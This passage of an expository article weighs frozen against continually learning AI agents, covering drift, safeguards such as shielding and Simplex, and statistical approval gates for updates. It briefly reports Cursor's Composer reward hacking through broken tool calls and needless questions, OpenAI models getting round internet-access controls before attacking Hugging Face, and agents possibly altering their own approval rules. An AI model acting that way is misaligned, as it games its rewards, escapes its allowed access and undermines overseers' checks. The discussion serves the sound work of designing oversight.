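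If engineers freeze the setting when it is exactly right, its error after *t* trips is the sum of *t* random movements. The expected squared error is therefore *qt*, which grows without limit.

A learning robot instead moves its setting a fraction *a* of the way towards each reading. If its error on one trip is *e*, its error on the next is

(1 − *a*)*e* + *a* × (reading error) − (movement of the correct offset).

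These three terms are independent, so once the learner has settled down, its expected squared error *V* satisfies *V* = (1 − *a*)²*V* + *a*²*r* + *q*. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*q* + *a*²*r*) / (*a*(2 − *a*)).

With *q* = 0.0001, *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, the correct offset typically moves by a hundredth of a degree per trip, and a reading is typically wrong by a whole degree. The learner settles at a squared error of about 0.01, or a typical error of a tenth of a degree. The frozen setting becomes less accurate than that after about 100 trips, which is one day's work for each of the operator's robots. If the learner also starts with the right setting, it becomes more accurate than the frozen one slightly sooner, after 81 trips.

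If *q* is 0, the result reverses. The frozen setting stays perfect, while the learner settles at a squared error of about 0.005 because it keeps reacting to noise.

The learner also has to react at the right speed. When *q* is much smaller than *r*, the best step size is about √(*q*/*r*), which is 0.01 here. A step size ten times too large or too small multiplies the squared error by about five. With the best step size, the learner becomes more accurate than the frozen setting after about √(*r*/*q*) trips. If the variance of the drift were a hundredth as large, this would take ten times as long.

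A frozen setting can be less accurate than a learner's and still be good enough. If the robot drives acceptably with a typical error of half a degree, the frozen setting lasts for 2,500 trips, or 25 days. The calculation assumes that the offset can wander indefinitely. If it only varied from trip to trip around a fixed centre, the best setting would be that centre, and learning would only add noise.

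### When the best agent never stops learning

Some researchers make endless learning part of how they define a problem. Abel and colleagues, for example, call a problem "continual" if all its best agents keep switching between base policies forever.

Abel and colleagues give the example of ten mazes with the same layout of squares but different walls and rewards. At every step, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that another maze replaces the current one. The agent sees which square it is on, but not which maze it is in or when the maze changes. Each maze has a different best policy, so an agent that settles on one policy will soon be using the wrong one. Abel and colleagues ran two versions of a standard learning algorithm 250 times. The version with a constant step size earned more reward on average than the one whose step size shrank to zero, a result they call unsurprising.

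The example doesn't quite show that the agent's parameters have to keep changing, because each of its base policies looks only at the current square. A larger network could store a route for all ten mazes and use its memory to work out which one it is in, just as the frozen robot hand inferred the size of its cube. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, any continual problem stops being continual under some other choice of base policies. But they argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because limits on memory and computing determine which policies engineers can build. For an engineer, the useful question is therefore whether a frozen agent small enough to build could handle all the conditions it will meet.

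They also prove that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever settle on a base policy. An engineer who needs to be sure that an agent has stopped learning has to switch off its updates.

### Learning in a world that stays the same

Continued learning can help even if the environment's rules never change. Sutton, Koop and Silver argued this in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), using a simple prediction task and the board game Go. Tracking means continually adjusting to recent experience instead of converging on one permanent answer.

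In the prediction task in *Investigating Experience* (Koop, 2008), an agent wanders at random along a loop of ten black squares followed by ten white ones. On some steps it looks at the colour beneath it, and it has to predict the probability of seeing black using a single adjustable number. The best fixed prediction is 50 percent, which gives an average loss of 0.69, where lower is better. An agent that adjusted its number after each look had a loss of 0.10 if it looked on 80 percent of steps and 0.45 if it looked on 20 percent. The squares never changed, but the agent stayed in one colour for a while, so its last observation helped predict the next one.

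The agents played Go on a five-by-five board. One agent learned its weights from 250,000 practice games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking agent began every game with random weights and played 10,000 simulated games from the current position before each move. It won 62.5 percent of its games when both agents judged positions by single points, and 86.5 percent when they used patterns of up to three by three. It also used less than half as much computing time. The tracking agent learned which patterns were good in the game it was playing, whereas the fixed weights recorded which are good in general.

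These results support giving an agent memory more than they count against freezing it. In the prediction task, a fixed rule that predicts the last colour seen would also beat the permanent 50 percent. In Go, the tracking agent discarded what it had learned after each game, so every game started from the same conditions, like the warehouse robot's trips with an empty memory. The agent learned only in simulated games.

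Koop reports that David Silver later combined weights from long practice with temporary weights learned during the game. Against the Go program GnuGo at its weakest level, his agent won 5 percent of games with only the long-practice weights, 18 percent with only the temporary weights, and 32 percent with both. The long-practice weights could stay fixed while the temporary ones adapted.

### Four kinds of change and a rusting pendulum

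Behdin and colleagues make the broadest case for learning after release. They accept that some agents can stop. A program that has provably solved draughts can't improve by playing more. But they argue that most real environments are too complicated for any agent to represent fully, and that deployment brings four kinds of change:

- The agent's own actions change what happens next, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
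- The environment changes for other reasons, such as the seasons, the market or worn equipment.
- People change what they want the agent to do, perhaps because a regulation or a safety rule has changed.
- The agent meets situations that its training never included.

In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) similarly classify such problems by the scope of the change and what drives it.

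Continued learning helps more with some of the four than with others. It helps with gradual wear for the same reason it helps with a slippery floor. If people's goals change, the agent can adapt only after somebody changes its reward, and engineers could then train a replacement instead. Rare situations, like the workers with ladders, give the agent little to learn from. Behdin and colleagues mention "black swan" events, which are rare and have severe consequences, and which an agent may wrongly treat as impossible.

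To demonstrate the effect of wear, one experiment simulated a pendulum with a rusting joint. The agent had to swing a rod upright and keep it there by applying one of seven twisting forces. Friction slowed the rod in proportion to its speed, and this friction grew faster and faster during the experiment, with some random variation. One agent kept learning through a single run of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved snapshots of it every 30,000 steps and ran them without further updates.

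With an ordinary pendulum, the frozen snapshots did as well as the learner once it had mastered the task. With the rusting pendulum, the snapshots got worse as the joint stiffened because they had never learned to use the larger forces it required, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared in 30 runs.

The experiment shows that drift can make a good policy fail, but its conditions favour the learner. The friction changes gradually in one direction, the agent receives an accurate reward at every step, and dropping the rod harms nobody. The comparison also left out a frozen policy trained on a range of friction levels, which is how engineers would normally prepare for rust. Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

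### How quickly do frozen models age?

Measurements on real data show that models often get worse with age, though most of these measurements concern models that make predictions rather than agents that act. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather. Performance declined with age in 91 percent of the cases. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. The steady decline in the steering example is only one possible pattern, so an engineer can't safely predict a model's useful life by extending its first few months in a straight line.

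Different parts of a model's performance can also decline at different rates. In 2017, Sharon Davis and colleagues studied models that predict acute kidney injury in patients at US veterans' hospitals. They built the models on one year of admissions and tested them on the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital could correct much of that error by adjusting how it converts scores into risks, without retraining the model.

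Language models become outdated because the world changes after their training data is collected. Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren generated forecasting questions from daily news for *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025), and found that models' accuracy fell as their training data became out of date. Giving the models recent articles could improve their answers, but the downward trend remained. In-context adaptation can therefore delay this decline but not prevent it. Questions about the news are a severe test, though. Having two-year-old knowledge may hardly affect an agent that renames files, but an agent that writes code will soon encounter software libraries that have changed.

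### What Cursor and Lyft measured

Behdin and colleagues give two examples of commercial agents that improved by learning from their users. The first is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and lets them accept it with a keypress. They report that continual learning led to 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) compares a new model with Cursor's previous one, not a model that keeps learning with a frozen copy of the same model. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Assuming that 28 percent is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to ignore. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions,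 they would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject 54 instead of 75.

Jain explains the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should make it only when the chance is above 25 percent. The real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the suggestion's size.

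In the terms used for the warehouse robots, Cursor Tab is a rapid series of frozen agents rather than a single agent that changes with every keystroke. The training method needs data from the current policy, so Cursor releases a checkpoint, collects users' reactions to it and trains the next one. This cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, so each checkpoint may handle roughly 30 million before the next one replaces it.

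Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, Cursor says that each retraining cycle takes about five hours and that it releases a checkpoint only if the results are good. In tests on users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are modest for such frequent retraining, although small gains can accumulate.

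Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers is closer to a real learning agent. Since 2021 it has updated its estimates from the outcomes of its matches as they arrive. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city and so changes which matches are possible later. Behdin and colleagues take their results from a 2024 account by Xabi Azagirre and colleagues at Lyft. The company credits the system with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

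Lyft tested the system by repeatedly switching between policies in live use, which is a strong way to measure the effect of replacing one with the other. But the new system also valued matches in a new way. The result doesn't show how much of the gain a frozen copy would have achieved, or how quickly it would have fallen behind. In its account of the system, Lyft says that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

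### Is a frozen policy any safer?

Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative" to learning ones. They write that because the world changes, a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs human intervention, which is also risky. They are right that a safety test goes out of date. But a learning agent has risks of its own, such as forgetting old skills, so which agent is safer depends on which risk grows faster.

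Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent keeps receiving a reward that people can trust. They acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt the learning signal. In the steering example, if a bump bends the robot's sensor so that every reading is half a degree too high, the learner follows the readings and settles about half a degree away from the correct offset, which adds 0.25 to its squared error. The frozen setting ignores the sensor and would take 2,500 trips to become that inaccurate through drift.

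A reward can also mislead an agent even when every measurement is accurate. Cursor reports that Composer engaged in reward hacking, finding ways to score well without doing the job well. According to a summary by daily.dev, the model learned to issue broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Cursor's staff could catch this because they examined checkpoints, and they could correct it by changing the reward. An agent that updated itself without such review would have kept reinforcing these behaviors.

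Many agents have no usable reward after release. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) point out that providing one is often impractical and may take substantial engineering. They developed a method that lets an agent with a camera adapt without a reward. During training, the network also learns to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive images. These predictions can still be checked against the agent's actual actions after release, so the network can keep training on this task, which adjusts the part that processes images. The part that chooses actions from the processed images stays fixed.

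The method improved performance in 31 of 36 environments. In a simulated walking task with unfamiliar colours, it raised the average score from 406 to 468, although training on varied colours in advance did better, at 594. The adaptation can help an agent see properly under new lighting, but it provides no feedback on whether an action was good. The agent also returns to its trained parameters at the start of each episode, so the changes don't accumulate.

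Safety also depends on how much harm one error does. Cursor's simplified reward would have the model make suggestions that programmers reject almost three times out of four, because ignoring one takes only a moment. A poor match at Lyft wastes a few minutes. Both companies can therefore learn from huge numbers of mistakes, but the warehouse robot can't. If drift raised its collision rate to 1 in 1,000 trips, a robot making 100 trips a day would have only one collision every ten days to learn from. It might learn sooner from near misses, but only if the engineers had evidence that near misses predict collisions well.

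Average reward can hide this difference. *Ergodic Risk Measures* notes that the performance measure in Abel and colleagues' definition can be viewed as risk-neutral, so a large rare loss counts the same as many small losses with the same total. Suppose one agent earns 1 point on every trip. Another earns 1.2 points on 999 trips and loses 100 on the thousandth, for an average of about 1.1. The second agent scores higher, but an operator might reasonably refuse to use it if the loss of 100 represents a serious injury.

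The claim is therefore convincing for an agent that faces fast change, gets frequent and reliable feedback, and makes mistakes that do little harm. For an agent whose errors are rare and dangerous, a frozen policy can be safer while its tests remain relevant. Human intervention contributes to that safety because it gives engineers a chance to test the replacement policy. Behdin and colleagues also recommend keeping a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, and a fallback is most useful if learning hasn't changed it since its last test.

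### Learners can lose the ability to learn

An agent that never stops training may gradually become worse at learning, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. The network has trouble acquiring new skills, which is different from catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses old ones.

In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. In one experiment, they gave a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in pictures. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear network achieves, even though the tasks didn't get systematically harder.

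One cause is that parts of the network stop responding. Suppose a unit in the robot's braking network computes ReLU(*x* − 1), where the speed *x* is always between 0.5 and 1.5. If an update changes this to ReLU(*x* − 2), the unit returns 0 at every speed the robot reaches. A small change to its weights no longer affects the output, so the learning rule leaves them unchanged, and the unit may stay inactive permanently. After many tasks, a network can have a large number of such units.

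Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. The resets keep the network able to learn, but they are another change for testers to consider, because a unit that contributes little in ordinary driving might matter in an emergency.

The training algorithm can cause trouble too. Behdin and colleagues cite work showing that Adam and RMSProp, two very common algorithms, were unsuitable for adjusting the step size in a simple continual-learning problem. They regard such difficulties as faults in present methods and maintain that the environment still calls for continued learning. That distinction is fair, but an engineer has to choose among existing methods. A frozen network may contain just as many inactive units, but it doesn't need them to learn.

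### Should a benchmark score the learner or the result?

Researchers can compare two learning methods by measuring how well each agent performs while it learns, or by stopping the learning and testing the resulting policies. The choice can change which method wins. Suppose one robot delivers 80 bins an hour from its first day, while another delivers 60 for 100 days and 90 from then on. The second robot does better in a test of the final policies. But if both work the same hours, the second robot's total stays lower until day 300.

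Researchers have argued about whether to stop learning during evaluation on the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection of Atari games. A common practice was to pause training at intervals, test the current policy without learning, and report the best result of the run. In 2018, Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended instead reporting the average score over the latest training games at fixed points in the run. This gives credit for steady learning, removes the advantage of picking a lucky snapshot, and makes a separate test phase unnecessary.

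The argument for testing these agents after training is that most of them will be frozen in use. Exploration lowers the score an agent gets during training, but engineers intend to turn exploration off. That score also averages over many policies, when they will release only one. Koop objects that strictly separating training from testing hides the value of adapting to the present. The tracking Go agent is an extreme case, because freezing it before a game would make it play with random weights.

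Whether to test an agent frozen or while it learns depends on how it will be used. If engineers will release a fixed snapshot, they should test that snapshot on fresh trials. If the agent will learn in use, they should score it while it learns and count every mistake. Published scores are misleading when researchers use one measure to support a claim about the other kind of agent.

Even a score taken during learning can overstate an agent's ability. Researchers often try many step sizes over complete runs and report the best result. In the steering example, this would show that *a* should be 0.01, but a robot starting work doesn't yet know how fast its wheels will wear. Behdin and colleagues therefore want the agent to do this tuning during deployment, with any reward lost in the process counted in its score. They also warn that average reward over a long run is meaningful only if the agent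 can recover from its mistakes. A robot that drives off the loading dock in its first week receives no reward afterwards, so its long-run average is the same however well it drove before the accident.

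## How can a deployed agent be updated without losing the evidence from its tests?

Engineers have several options between never changing a robot and changing it after every trip. These options differ in what may change and in how much of the old test evidence still applies afterwards.

### Replacing one frozen version with another

In a versioned update, engineers replace one frozen agent with another that they have adapted and tested separately. The warehouse robots keep running snapshot 14 and record their trips. The engineers train a copy on the recordings, test it on fresh trips and install it on a few robots. If nothing goes wrong, they install it on the rest of the fleet. Each robot keeps snapshot 14 in storage so that the engineers can switch back.

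An update may change anything in the policy, so the new version needs its own test trips. The old record is still evidence about snapshot 14, so that snapshot remains a tested fallback as long as the warehouse doesn't change much.

Releasing in stages limits the damage if a bad version gets through. Suppose the new version collides once in 100 trips. If all 200 robots ran it, at 100 trips a day each, it would cause about 200 collisions on the first day. If only two robots ran it, it would cause about two, with an 87 percent chance of at least one. But if it collides on two trips in 1,000, which is still twice the limit, the chance of a collision among those two robots on the first day is only 33 percent, so a staged release can't replace the full test.

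How often the engineers need to update depends on the drift. In the steering example, the expected squared error of a frozen setting grows by *q* on every trip. If the robot can tolerate a squared error of 0.01 and *q* is 0.000001, a setting lasts for

0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000 trips,

or 100 days. If *q* is 0.00001, it lasts for only 1,000 trips, or ten days.

A full retest takes 2,995 trips. The engineers have plenty of time for this with the slower drift, but with the faster drift, a robot that made all the trips itself would exceed the tolerance a third of the way through. Several robots can share the trips, but at 500 trips a day the test still takes six days.

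Suppose that all the robots wear in the same way, and that each new version is exactly right for the day when the engineers collected its training data. By the time a version passes its tests, each robot has made another 600 trips, so the version has only 400 left before it exceeds the tolerance. If the engineers start on its successor immediately, the successor is ready 600 trips later, so the robots spend a third of their time outside the tolerance. With a second test area, the engineers could start a new candidate every three days and replace each version in time, but they would pay for twice as much testing.

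*ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a language-model agent one skill at a time. When the agent gets a task, it looks up records of similar earlier tasks. From time to time, the system trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on some of these records while the base model stays frozen. It then compares the adapted model without the records against the base model with them, on examples kept out of training. The adapter can replace the records for a skill only if it scores above a fixed minimum and meets a set margin relative to the base model. If the adapter fails, the skill keeps its previously approved version.

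Using separate adapters preserves more evidence than replacing the whole agent, because a skill that passed with one adapter keeps using that adapter. But the system has to recognise which skill each request needs. The examples test single actions from recorded situations, which may miss mistakes that build up over a whole task, so Yang and colleagues test complete tasks separately.

### Letting a small part adapt

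Engineers can avoid retesting after every change if they check all the permitted changes in advance. In bounded adaptation, only a small part of the policy can change, and only within set limits.

The small braking network shows how a proof can cover such changes. Suppose the robot may adjust one coefficient, *c*, so that the braking force at speed *x* is

*y* = 2 ReLU(*x*) − *c* ReLU(*x* − 1).

The force must be at least 0.75 at every speed between 0.5 and 1.5. Below a speed of 1, *c* has no effect and the force is at least 1. From 1 to 1.5, the force changes linearly from 2 to 3 − 0.5*c*, so it stays at or above 0.75 as long as *c* is no more than 4.5. If a fixed piece of software keeps *c* between 0 and 4.5, the robot can adjust *c* after every trip and the proof will still hold.

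Extending evidence from test trips in this way takes more testing. If the robot can choose among ten steering offsets, the engineers could test each for 2,995 trips, which would take 60 days. They would also have to make the robot keep one offset for a whole trip, as it did in testing, and test each offset in the conditions where the robot will use it. Five adjustable numbers with ten possible values each would give 100,000 combinations, which would take about 300 million trips to test. Unless the adjustable part is very small, the engineers therefore need a proof.

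Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, study how to steer an approved policy towards a new goal without changing its parameters. They train a second policy, ρ, that reflects the new goal, and combine it with the frozen policy π. The new probability of each action *a* is proportional to

π(*a*)^α × ρ(*a*)^(1−α),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the result follows the frozen policy.

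Suppose the robot meets a blocked aisle. The frozen policy waits with probability 0.8, turns back with probability 0.2 and never pushes past. The second policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. With α at 0.5, the combined policy waits 56 percent of the time and turns back 44 percent of the time. It never pushes past, because the frozen policy's probability of zero makes the product zero.

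With a finite list of actions, the combined policy can therefore take only actions that the frozen policy might have taken. If engineers have proved that no sequence of actions open to the frozen policy leads to some bad result, the proof still holds under steering. A measured collision rate no longer applies, because steering changes how often the robot takes each action. The protection also requires the frozen policy to give the unwanted action a probability of exactly zero. If the frozen policy pushed past one time in 1,000, the combined policy would do so about 24 times as often.

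In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, simulated robots chose from a continuous range of movements, and their policies never ruled any out completely, so the guarantee for finite lists didn't apply. Across 12 combinations of environment and goal, steering improved the score in four, made no clear difference in five and reduced it in three. These results are somewhat favourable to the method because they use the steering strength that worked best in each case. All three failures involved a goal that emphasised speed, where the frozen policy was already close to its limit. The method's main advantage was staying close to the frozen policy when the second policy was poor or random, whereas simply averaging the two policies failed badly.

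Restricting what can adapt may also make learning easier. *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (Ni, Zhao and Song, 2026) studies frozen models that turn random numbers into robot movements. In simulation, each model took 28 random numbers. Ni and colleagues found the eight combinations that affected the movements most, let a small learner control those and left the rest random. On one task, the robot succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when the learner controlled all 28 numbers.

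They also tried the method on a humanoid robot that had to put a screwdriver in its place. The robot succeeded in two of ten trials with the frozen model alone and in six of ten with the learned steering. If the steering made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 8 percent of the time. Ni and colleagues don't claim that the steered inputs always resemble those the model saw in training, so freezing the model doesn't guarantee familiar movements.

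### Learning behind a fixed safeguard

Another option is to let the whole policy learn and put a fixed safeguard between it and the motors. Lui Sha described a well-known version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It has a complicated controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch. The complicated controller is normally in control, but the switch transfers control to the simple one before the system reaches a state the simple one couldn't recover from.

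For the warehouse robot, the simple controller could just brake. From its top speed, the robot can travel just over 0.71 metres before it stops, including the distance it covers before its next decision. The switch must therefore act while a stationary obstacle is still at least 0.72 metres away. At lower speeds, the switch can act later.

This calculation covers any command the learning policy could give, so the guarantee still holds after every update to that policy. The engineers can install a policy they haven't tested, and the robot will still stop for anything stationary that the safeguard detects. But, like the earlier closed-loop proofs, this guarantee fails if the floor is more slippery than the engineers assumed.

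Shielding is a similar idea, which Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. To build one, engineers need a simplified model of the environment and a precise safety rule. A program marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the agent can't avoid reaching a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

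Suppose the robot is driving towards the edge of a loading dock. At each step it can change its speed by at most one square per step, and then it moves. If it is on the last square at a speed of 2, it can slow only to 1, which takes it over the edge. The program therefore marks that state, although the robot hasn't fallen yet. The shield then has to stop the robot from reaching it. For example, if the robot is two squares further back at a speed of 1, the shield doesn't let it speed up.

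After an update, only the evidence about the safeguard still applies, and it covers only what the safeguard controls. A new policy may deliver fewer bins or trigger the safeguard all day. If the engineers have only tested the safeguard, rather than proved that it works, even its safety record may not apply to the new policy. Suppose the safeguard fails in one emergency out of 1,000. With a policy that causes one emergency every ten trips, the robot collides once in 10,000 trips. With a more aggressive policy that causes two emergencies on every trip, it collides on two trips in 1,000, which is over the limit. A learning policy may well become more aggressive, because the safeguard prevents most of the collisions that would have taught it to be careful. Engineers can reduce this problem by penalising the policy whenever the safeguard has to act.

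For an agent that runs commands on a computer, a safeguard could be a rule in the operating system that stops it from changing files outside one folder. The rule works whatever the agent learns, as long as the agent can't get round it. OpenAI's models did get round the controls on their internet access before they attacked Hugging Face.

### How repeated approval goes wrong

An agent that receives many updates can get worse even if each update passes a reasonable test. One cause is that the more updates engineers test, the more likely it is that a worthless one passes by chance. If they test 20 worthless updates and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

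Another cause is the margin the test allows. No finite test can show that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so testers usually ask whether it is worse by more than a small amount. If the margin is one percentage point, an update that loses half a point is acceptable. After ten such updates, the agent has lost five points, although each version was within the margin of the one before it.

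Statisticians call this bio-creep when it happens to drugs. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five percentage points and at least one improved.

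In one simulation, each new model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Any single update was acceptable, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. Feng and colleagues compared several approval rules in this simulation and in others where the proposed models could improve. The table gives the average sensitivity of the last approved model.

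| Approval rule | Models that slowly get worse | Models that improve, then alternately decline and recover | Models retrained on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the last approved model | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with all earlier approved models, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

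Comparing each update only with the last approved model allowed bio-creep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approved updates. Comparing each update only with the first model kept the software from falling far below its original standard, but it could still lose later improvements. The remedy was to compare each update with every earlier approved version, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure.

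The error budget limits the probability of a bad approval due to chance. Each new set of tests uses up part of the budget, and that part is restored once the tests are old enough. Another version of the rule also replenishes the budget when a model proves better than the previous benchmark.

These rules are slower to approve good updates. When every proposed model was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole simulation was 75.3 percent with the rule in the last row of the table and 79.0 percent when the software accepted every proposal. Feng and colleagues also found that the rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

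A more serious limitation is that the rules work only if models that perform better now continue to do so. Otherwise, an update that looked good on recent patients could be worse for the next ones. When the ranking of the models kept changing over time, the same rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 percent, compared with 77.3 percent if the original model had been kept. The earlier guarantees require the data to come from the same distribution throughout. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses cases where the distribution changes. Engineers often update an agent because of such drift, so the earlier guarantees are likely to be least reliable when they are most needed.

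### Gates that engineers can check at any time

Engineers can automate approval with a statistical gate, a test that every update must pass before it takes effect. They will want to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are convinced. With an ordinary test, which is designed for a fixed number of trials, this leads to more false approvals because each check gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. To avoid this problem, Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, use a different kind of test to check updates to language models.

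An anytime-valid test stays reliable however often people look. It can use the same kind of gambler as the earlier argument about learning robots, except that this one doesn't bet everything on each trip. For a limit of one collision in 1,000 trips, the test could work as follows:

1. The gambler starts with £1 when the new version begins its test trips.
2. After each clean trip, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008.
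3. After each collision, it is multiplied by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2.
4. The engineers approve the version if the money ever reaches £20.

If the new version is exactly at the limit, the average multiplier is

0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.2 = 1,

so the gambler can't expect to make money. If the version is worse, the gambler loses money on average. Either way, the chance that the money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the test never ends. The engineers can therefore check after every trip. The figure of 0.0002 is their guess at the version's real collision rate. A bad guess makes the test slower but doesn't make it less reliable.

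The engineers no longer have to decide in advance how many collisions to allow, but they need to run more trips. A version with no collisions needs 3,743 trips instead of 2,995. A version with one collision needs about 5,750, compared with 4,740 if the engineers had decided in advance to allow one.

An anytime-valid certificate can't detect a fault that develops after it is issued, because its guarantee only limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes such a certificate for systems made of several agents. The software never withdraws it, and in one check it stayed in place through 340 consecutive failures. Engineers who want approval to lapse need a separate alarm. They could use a second gambler who bets on collisions, multiplying the money by 5 after each one and losing 0.4 percent of it after each clean trip. Two collisions in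 the first 50 trips would take this gambler past £20.

A series of updates also needs an error budget. *SGM* (2025), which describes a "Statistical Gödel Machine", proves that if the tests' error allowances total at most δ, the chance of ever accepting a bad change is also at most δ. This holds even if the agent uses earlier results to choose its next proposal. But each certificate applies only to the exact versions the system compared.

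The allowances have to shrink, or an endless series of tests would exceed any budget. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the *k*th test a share of the budget equal to

1 / (3.39 × *k* × (ln(*k* + 1))²).

If the warehouse engineers used this schedule with a total budget of 5 percent and simple collision-free tests, the first candidate would need about 3,480 clean trips, the tenth about 8,260 and the hundredth about 11,900. The number of trips required grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

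Sengupta builds such a gate into a system that edits the software around a frozen language model. The gate works in these steps:

1. The model proposes a change, such as a different limit on the number of steps.
2. The system runs the current and changed versions on the same tasks, with matching random settings.
3. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of the improvement, using the error allowance for that test.
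4. It reduces this estimate to allow for the possibility that the change will alter the kinds of situation the agent meets.
5. It accepts the change if the result is no worse than a small permitted loss. Otherwise it keeps the current version.

Because the comparison is with the current version, any permitted loss above zero could still allow the creep that Feng and colleagues describe. Sengupta also acknowledges that each statistical method is sound on its own, but that nobody has proved the guarantees still hold when an agent chooses its own changes and those changes affect its data.

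The experiments provide little evidence about the gate. Sengupta tested the system on 52 software-repair tasks. With one model, the control version solved 29, and the version with only the gate solved 36. But the gate had accepted no changes, so both versions ran the same configuration, and Sengupta attributes the difference to chance. The full system solved 34, a smaller gain over the control. It also excluded the gate, because one round of gating took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the other scheduled parts combined.

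A gate has to check each update separately because success with one doesn't guarantee anything about the next. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves this with two imaginary agents that start out solving one task in four. Both make the same first update, pass the same tests and then solve two in four. No evidence from that update could have told them apart, but one goes on to solve three in four while the other never improves again.

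The rules of the gate also have to stay fixed, or an agent could make its updates pass by changing them. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes such fixed rules for AI agents that carry out scientific studies. People approve in advance which decisions the agent may adapt and when it needs new permission, and the agent can't alter those rules. Waks and Glocker have implemented only part of the design so far.

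### Updates that break what used to work

An update can raise an agent's average score and still break cases that the old version handled correctly. Usama and Qadir found this when they trained a language model further on medical questions. Its accuracy on questions about other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points. But 7.7 percent of its answers to those questions switched between right and wrong, so about 4.4 percent became right and 3.3 percent became wrong.

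Such losses can matter more than one would expect from the average, because people adapt to an agent's habits. If workers have learned that the robots stop well before a crossing, a new version that stops later may startle them even if it collides less often in tests. Rerunning old cases after each update reveals only failures that somebody thought to test for.

Usama and Qadir propose a broader check. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update is meant to affect and publishes a code computed from that declaration, so nobody can change the declaration afterwards. The old and new models then answer the same real requests. Any changed decision on an input outside the declared set counts as leakage, whether the new decision is better or worse. The check only compares the two models' decisions, so it doesn't require correct answers. An anytime-valid test can certify that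 leakage is below a chosen limit.

When the models received ordinary extra training on a subject or a policy, only about 7 to 36 percent of the decisions that changed were inside the declared area. Usama and Qadir reduced this leakage by also training the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on a range of other questions. With this addition, several kinds of update could be certified as having less than 5 percent leakage after a few hundred to a few thousand requests. The addition also caused one of the two main models to lose part of a small improvement in medicine.

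The method works only for outputs that amount to a decision, such as a multiple-choice answer. No update received a certificate in open-ended conversation, where grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of replies even when the model was unchanged.

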